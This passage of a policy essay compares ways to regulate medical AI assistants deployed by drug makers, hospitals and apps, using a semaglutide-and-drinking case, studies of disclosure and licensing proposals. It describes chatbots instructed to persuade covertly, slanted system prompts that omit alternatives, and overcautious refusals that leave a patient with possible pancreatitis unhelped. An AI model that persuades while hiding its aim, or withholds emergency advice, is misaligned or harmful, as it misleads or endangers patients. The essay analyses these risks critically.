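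This evidence supports treating a drug company's assistant with suspicion, but it also weakens the case for trusting a hospital's. A hospital may accept industry grants or run a pharmacy that earns money from semaglutide. Limits based on the type of deployer would miss these financial interests. Regulators could base the limits on the interests themselves, but they would then have to investigate each deployer.

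*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) holds model developers to a stricter standard of loyalty. A fiduciary is someone who must act in another person's interest, as a trustee does. The paper argues that a developer has a conflict of interest when what keeps users engaged, and so benefits the developer, differs from what is good for them. It would treat this conflict as a breach of loyalty even if nobody was harmed, and it recommends independent reviews of how developers train and evaluate their models.

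The argument applies at least as well to a deployer that writes a system prompt. But Novo Nordisk will always have an interest in selling semaglutide, so a strict duty of loyalty might prevent it from offering patients an assistant at all. That would be a loss, because patients reasonably ask manufacturers how to store an injection pen or what to do after a missed dose.

### Risk-based limits

A wrong dose does the same damage whoever recommends it. Limits based on risk would therefore be the same for Novo Nordisk, a hospital and an app company, but stricter for an instruction to change a dose than for a summary of research. They could also allow more technical answers for doctors than for patients.

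FDA's August 2026 discussion paper takes this approach with its two scales of risk. Similarly, the American Medical Association has asked Congress for FDA review when a chatbot's output functions as clinical care rather than general information, according to Medical Economics' *AMA presses Congress for guardrails on AI chatbots* (2026).

Risk-based limits work well against dangerous instructions but poorly against slanted ones. For example, a model might ask patients who mention alcohol whether they would prefer a weekly injection to a daily tablet. The question carries almost no risk in any one conversation, but across a million conversations it could lead many people to ask for semaglutide injections when naltrexone tablets would have suited them better.

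### A protected minimum

Anthropic's constitution for Claude already has this structure, with emergency referrals among the things that deployers can't remove. A legal minimum for health assistants might require every deployer's assistant to:

- direct users to urgent care when they describe a dangerous symptom, and warn them about serious dangers related to their question
- avoid false statements
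- tell users when it can't discuss a subject, and suggest where else they could ask

The argument for separating these duties from other limits is that the duties rarely help anyone sell a drug. FDA's reasons for restricting off-label promotion, such as encouraging companies to run trials, do not apply to telling someone to call 911. Role-based limits could then be fairly strict for manufacturers without endangering patients.

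The hardest part is deciding which warnings to make mandatory. Patient groups, doctors and politicians could each propose another, and users would probably stop reading a long list. A longer list would also face more First Amendment objections, because it would force deployers to say more. If the list stays short, the role-based limits, with their weaknesses, will still govern most disputes about semaglutide and alcohol.

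### The semaglutide question under each approach

The table gives sample answers to the patient who takes Ozempic for diabetes and asks whether it would also help them drink less. The hospital's assistant can see that the patient also takes insulin.

| Approach | Drug maker | Hospital | Consumer app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single standard | "Possibly. FDA hasn't approved Ozempic for this. Small trials found less heavy drinking but excluded people with diabetes. Approved medicines exist." | The same answer, plus a warning about insulin and alcohol | The same answer as the drug maker's |
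| Role-based limits | "FDA hasn't approved Ozempic for this, so I can't discuss it. Please ask your doctor." | "Possibly, but the trials excluded people with diabetes. Drinking while you take insulin can also cause dangerously low blood sugar. Shall I ask your doctor about naltrexone?" | "Possibly, but the trials were small and excluded people with diabetes. We don't sell any of these medicines. Do you take insulin?" |
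| Risk-based limits | "Small trials found less heavy drinking, but not in people with diabetes. Don't change your dose without talking to your doctor." | The same answer, plus a warning about insulin and alcohol | The same answer as the drug maker's |
| Protected minimum | "I can't discuss that use. Your doctor can explain the approved treatments for drinking problems. If you drink heavily, stopping suddenly can be dangerous." | Its role-based answer, plus the warning about stopping suddenly | Its role-based answer, plus the warning about stopping suddenly |

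The choice of approach matters most for the drug maker. Under role-based limits alone, its assistant tells the patient very little. With the protected minimum, the assistant also tells the patient that approved treatments for problem drinking exist and that stopping drinking suddenly can be dangerous, but the company still can't promote semaglutide as a treatment for drinking.

The single standard and the risk-based limits produce similar answers here, but they would differ if the patient asked what dose to take. Both would let any deployer report the doses from the Copenhagen trial, but the risk-based limits would require more testing before an assistant could recommend a dose to this patient. If a doctor asked instead, risk-based limits might let Novo Nordisk's assistant discuss the trial in detail.

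### An emergency at an unapproved dose

Now suppose the patient has been injecting 4 mg of Ozempic a week, twice the maximum on the label, to drink less. They have severe stomach pain that spreads to their back, and they keep vomiting. They ask Novo Nordisk's assistant whether to take the next injection.

These can be symptoms of acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas that can be fatal. The Ozempic label includes a warning about it, and heavy drinking can also cause it. A good answer would be: "Don't take the next injection. Go to an emergency department now, or call 911 if you can't get there safely. Tell the staff how much Ozempic you've taken and how much you drink."

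Strict role-based limits could leave the assistant silent. A company that wanted to avoid any discussion of unapproved uses might block every conversation that mentions drinking or a dose above 2 mg, including this one. The law doesn't require such a block, because telling someone to stop taking a drug and get help does not promote the drug. Manufacturers also have to collect reports of side effects and pass serious ones to FDA, whatever dose the patient took. But a company's lawyers might prefer a refusal to the risk of an improper answer.

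A single standard requiring everything an assistant says to be true would allow the assistant to stay silent on a subject, but would not require it to. Novo Nordisk could instruct the assistant to discuss only how to use the injection pen, and the assistant would break no rule by ignoring the pain.

Risk-based limits could also produce an unhelpful answer. FDA's paper treats advice about going to the emergency department as high-risk, so a company that had not tested its assistant for this might have it reply, "I can't give medical advice. Please contact your doctor." On a Saturday night, that reply could delay the patient's care by many hours. It would fail the tests FDA has suggested, but those tests would apply only to companies that submitted their product as a medical device.

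Only the protected minimum would forbid the drug maker's assistant from staying silent. But that rule could not ensure that the model recognized the emergency, which ChatGPT Health often failed to do in tests. Regulators would therefore have to test whether models recognize emergencies, as well as check that the system prompt contains the right instruction.

The same gap could affect the other two deployers. The hospital would have a strong reason to answer, because ignoring such symptoms could be malpractice. An app company doesn't have patients in that sense, so under a single standard its assistant could also change the subject.

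### Moving the answer to another deployer

If Novo Nordisk's assistant can't discuss drinking but an app company's can, Novo Nordisk has a reason to fund the app. A single standard or risk-based limits would remove this incentive because both assistants would follow the same rules. Under role-based limits, regulators have to trace who influenced the assistant. The protected minimum has the same problem for everything above the minimum, but the patient would get the emergency advice from either assistant.

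If regulators discovered such an arrangement only later, telling patients about it might not undo the effect. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, and those an assistant had persuaded kept it about as often as the others. The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the choice again. Most of those who had kept their book chose to keep it again. The share who kept it fell by about five percentage points in the groups the assistant had tried to persuade, compared with about one point among people who had used the search page.

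Patients might react more strongly if they learned that a drug company had influenced advice about their health. But the experiment suggests that stopping hidden sponsorship before launch is better than correcting it later. One option is to require app companies to keep a record of any instructions or source material that a manufacturer supplied or approved, and to give the record to FDA on request.

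### Hospitals that leave out care they do not offer

A deployer can also narrow an assistant's answers for its own benefit. A hospital without an addiction clinic might instruct its assistant to discuss only the services it provides. Patients who asked about drinking would then hear about its other services but not about an addiction program across town.

Catholic hospitals in the United States provide evidence of how limits specific to an institution work without AI. They follow the Catholic bishops' directives, which restrict contraception, sterilization and abortion. *Most Catholic hospitals don't advertise restrictions on healthcare* (Kelly, 2019) describes a study of the websites of 646 such hospitals. Of these, 79% stated that they were Catholic, but only 28% explained how this might affect patients' care.

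Many patients don't know about the restrictions. UChicago Medicine's *Many U.S. women don't realize they're seeking reproductive care at Catholic hospitals* reports that 37% of women whose main hospital for reproductive care was Catholic did not know its affiliation. Of those who got it wrong, two thirds thought the hospital was secular, and nearly half felt sure or very sure of their answer.

Some hospitals restrict information as well as treatment. One doctor described a form that listed places in town where patients could get contraception. According to Scholars Strategy Network, the hospital stopped giving it out after the local bishop tightened enforcement. Stulberg found that some hospitals encouraged or tolerated referrals, while at others doctors hid them from the administration. Hospital leaders sometimes wanted, for financial reasons, to keep a service and not send patients elsewhere,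 so religion was not the only motive.

A patient who takes semaglutide might ask a hospital's assistant about contraception, because the Ozempic label advises women to stop the drug at least two months before a planned pregnancy. If the assistant discussed only natural family planning, everything it said could be accurate, but the patient might never realize that the hospital had excluded the other methods.

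A single standard would catch this omission only if it required complete answers. Role-based limits might work better because they would reflect doctors' duty to explain alternatives. But limits based on the assumption that a hospital is loyal to its patients will work badly when the hospital's own policy causes the omission. Risk-based limits would probably miss it, since a general answer about contraception counts as low-risk.

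The protected minimum would handle a religious hospital's assistant best, if it required the assistant to say what it won't discuss. The hospital could comply with a short notice: "This hospital's assistant doesn't discuss most forms of contraception. Another clinic or a pharmacist can explain them." The hospital might object to the second sentence, because it tells patients where to find something the hospital considers wrong. The government could more easily defend requiring the first under the First Amendment, because it states a plain fact about the hospital's own service.

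### Limits that users cannot see

Role-based limits work better if patients know about them. A patient who gets a refusal from Novo Nordisk's assistant might conclude that semaglutide has no effect on drinking, when the company just can't discuss the subject. The same problem arises under any approach that lets a deployer narrow an assistant's answers. The obvious remedy is to disclose the limits, but how well that works depends heavily on what the deployer reveals.

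Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of disclosure with 1,500 adults in the UK. Each participant talked with a chatbot, presented as outreach from a campaign, that argued for one of 60 political policies. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and not to reveal that aim. One group saw no disclosure, a second saw a prominent label stating that the content came from AI, and a third saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

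Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure and by 13.1 points with the AI label. The label therefore had practically no effect, even though 98% of the group that saw it remembered it. Nearly everyone in all three groups already knew that they were talking to an AI. Among those who saw the instructions, support rose by only 6.3 points, about half as much.

This helps explain why the "Sponsored" labels in the e-book experiment made no clear difference. Those labels showed people which books the assistant favored but not how it would try to influence them. The two experiments also differed in other ways, and the instructions that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr revealed were unusually damning because they included an order to conceal the aim. The instruction "Discuss only approved uses" would look much more innocent, so showing it to patients might have a smaller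 effect.

The EU's AI Act has required chatbots to identify themselves as AI since August 2, 2026. The experiment suggests that this disclosure does little to help a patient who opens an assistant on the Ozempic website. A more useful notice would be: "Novo Nordisk makes Ozempic. It has told this assistant not to discuss unapproved uses or other companies' medicines."

Disclosing instructions can reduce the influence of good advice as well as bad. Participants who saw the instructions also thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported stronger penalties against it. A hospital that disclosed an instruction to encourage vaccination might persuade fewer people to get vaccinated, though patients are still entitled to know about the instruction.

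### What disclosure does in medicine

Doctors have disclosed their financial interests for years, with mixed results. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest field experiment in this area, with 1,903 patients at a large US academic hospital. Their doctors had each received more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. The researchers randomly chose which patients' appointment reminders would disclose these payments.

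Patients who received the letters knew more about their doctor's financial ties than other patients did, but they missed or canceled appointments no more often. Among the 867 patients who completed a survey afterward, the letters did not change trust in the doctor or the hospital. Explaining the risks or benefits of such payments made no difference. There was no sign that patients used the information to judge the advice.

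Disclosure can increase trust. *‘You feel like you’ve been duped’*, a British study of how doctors declare their interests, describes earlier US research on mailed disclosure letters. About a fifth of the patients who still remembered the letter three months later said they trusted their doctor more. This is surprising if the letters were meant to make patients more careful.

Something similar happened with men who had prostate cancer. University of Utah Health (2016) describes recordings of 219 patients talking with surgeons at Veterans Affairs hospitals. In 35 of the conversations, the surgeon admitted that surgeons tend to favor surgery. Of those 35 patients, 25 (71%) reportedly chose surgery, compared with 47 of the other 184 (about 26%). The surgeons who admitted the bias also recommended surgery more strongly, so the admission may not explain the whole difference.

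Publishing payments to all doctors may have had the opposite effect on trust. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* used repeated surveys of 1,388 adults. After the government began publishing the payments, people reported less trust in their own doctors, whether or not they knew their doctor had received any. Doctors who took no money may therefore have lost trust.

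Laboratory experiments suggest some reasons why disclosure can backfire. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, review studies in which advisers earned more when other people overestimated a value, such as the money in a jar of coins. Some advisers exaggerated more after disclosing this incentive, perhaps because they felt the warning freed them to put themselves first, or because they expected people to discount their advice. In six experiments, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The burden of disclosure*, found that disclosure could also make people feel more obliged to follow advice even when it reduced their trust in it.

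Other researchers found that disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to protect or could face penalties. Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made lying unrealistically easy to detect, whereas biased doctors often sincerely believe their own advice. Cain ran some of the original experiments, so he is partly defending his own work, but the point about doctors is plausible.

These problems probably apply unevenly to AI assistants. A patient can close a chat window without worrying about offending anyone, so they should feel less pressure to comply than in a doctor's office. But the people who write a model's system prompt, though not the model itself, might feel that a notice at the top of the page justifies a more one-sided assistant. Commercial bias is also easier to investigate when it comes from a system prompt, because the instruction is written down, whereas a doctor's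 bias may be unconscious.

### Proposals to license AI like clinicians

Several groups of researchers have proposed assessing medical AI the way states and professional boards assess doctors, with exams, supervised practice and periodic renewal. The proposals differ in whether they attach duties to the model, the finished product or the deployer.

In *JAMA* in April 2026, Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a licensing system for autonomous clinical AI. They define this as agents that make care decisions "without per-case clinician review", as quoted in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (Hodges, 2026). Bergman explained the details to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The AI would first have to match the median human score on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and on any relevant specialty exams. It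 would then work under supervision in a particular clinic. If it did well, it would receive a license for a defined set of tasks in that setting, with renewal every year or two.

A new federal office would issue the licenses. The clinic or hospital would also have to test the AI on its own patients, monitor it, and have it pass serious cases to a human. Bergman argues that "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", which is a good reason not to rely on an exam of the model alone. States could add rules to a national minimum on matters such as supervision, but those rules would not set different limits for drug companies and hospitals.

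Eric Bressman and colleagues made a similar proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2025. As Penn LDI describes it, a hospital committee would decide which of its licensed tasks the AI could perform there, much as hospitals grant privileges to surgeons. The supervising clinician and the hospital would be liable for higher-risk tasks, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained autonomy. This division makes sense if the developer controls how the AI behaves, but less sense if a hospital's system prompt caused the error.

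Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard proposed in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026 that an AI tool should pass exams, work under expert supervision, and retrain and recertify over time. *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) reports that they call this an oversight mechanism, not a regulatory scheme. They suggest that either FDA or a new public-private board could certify the tools. Their proposal focuses on the tool's competence and leaves open who would run the system, so it gives little guidance on what a deployer would owe patients.

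Oscar Freyer and colleagues, writing in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, focus on AI agents that carry out whole clinical workflows. According to TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025), they suggest that regulators could first choose not to enforce some device rules, then create voluntary routes to approval that rely more on monitoring after launch. In the longer term, an agent would earn more autonomy by performing well in training, as a junior doctor does.

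| Proposal | What an examiner would assess | Where the duties would fall |
|---|---|---|
| Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel | A specific AI doing defined tasks in one setting | The product and the deployer |
| Bressman and colleagues | The AI's competence, then its use in each hospital | The product, the deployer and, with more autonomy, the developer |
| Patel and Blumenthal | The AI tool | Mainly the product |
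| Freyer and colleagues | The AI agent as a medical product | Mainly the product |

FDA has said that doctors' training also inspired its suggestions for testing. According to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*, the proposed tests before launch would fit FDA's existing procedures, but some ideas for monitoring afterward might require new legal powers from Congress. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

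An assistant that only explained the semaglutide trials would not need a license under Bergman's proposal, because it would not be making decisions about care. Also, licensing mainly tests whether an AI is competent, whereas the dispute over drug companies is mostly about whose interests it serves. A model could get top marks in every exam and still follow a system prompt instruction never to mention naltrexone. Human doctors can also be tempted to put a company's interests first, but their license comes with professional duties to the patient.

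An examiner could test for this by comparing the product's answers with and without the deployer's system prompt. If the prompt made the product mention semaglutide more often and naltrexone less, the deployer would have to explain why.
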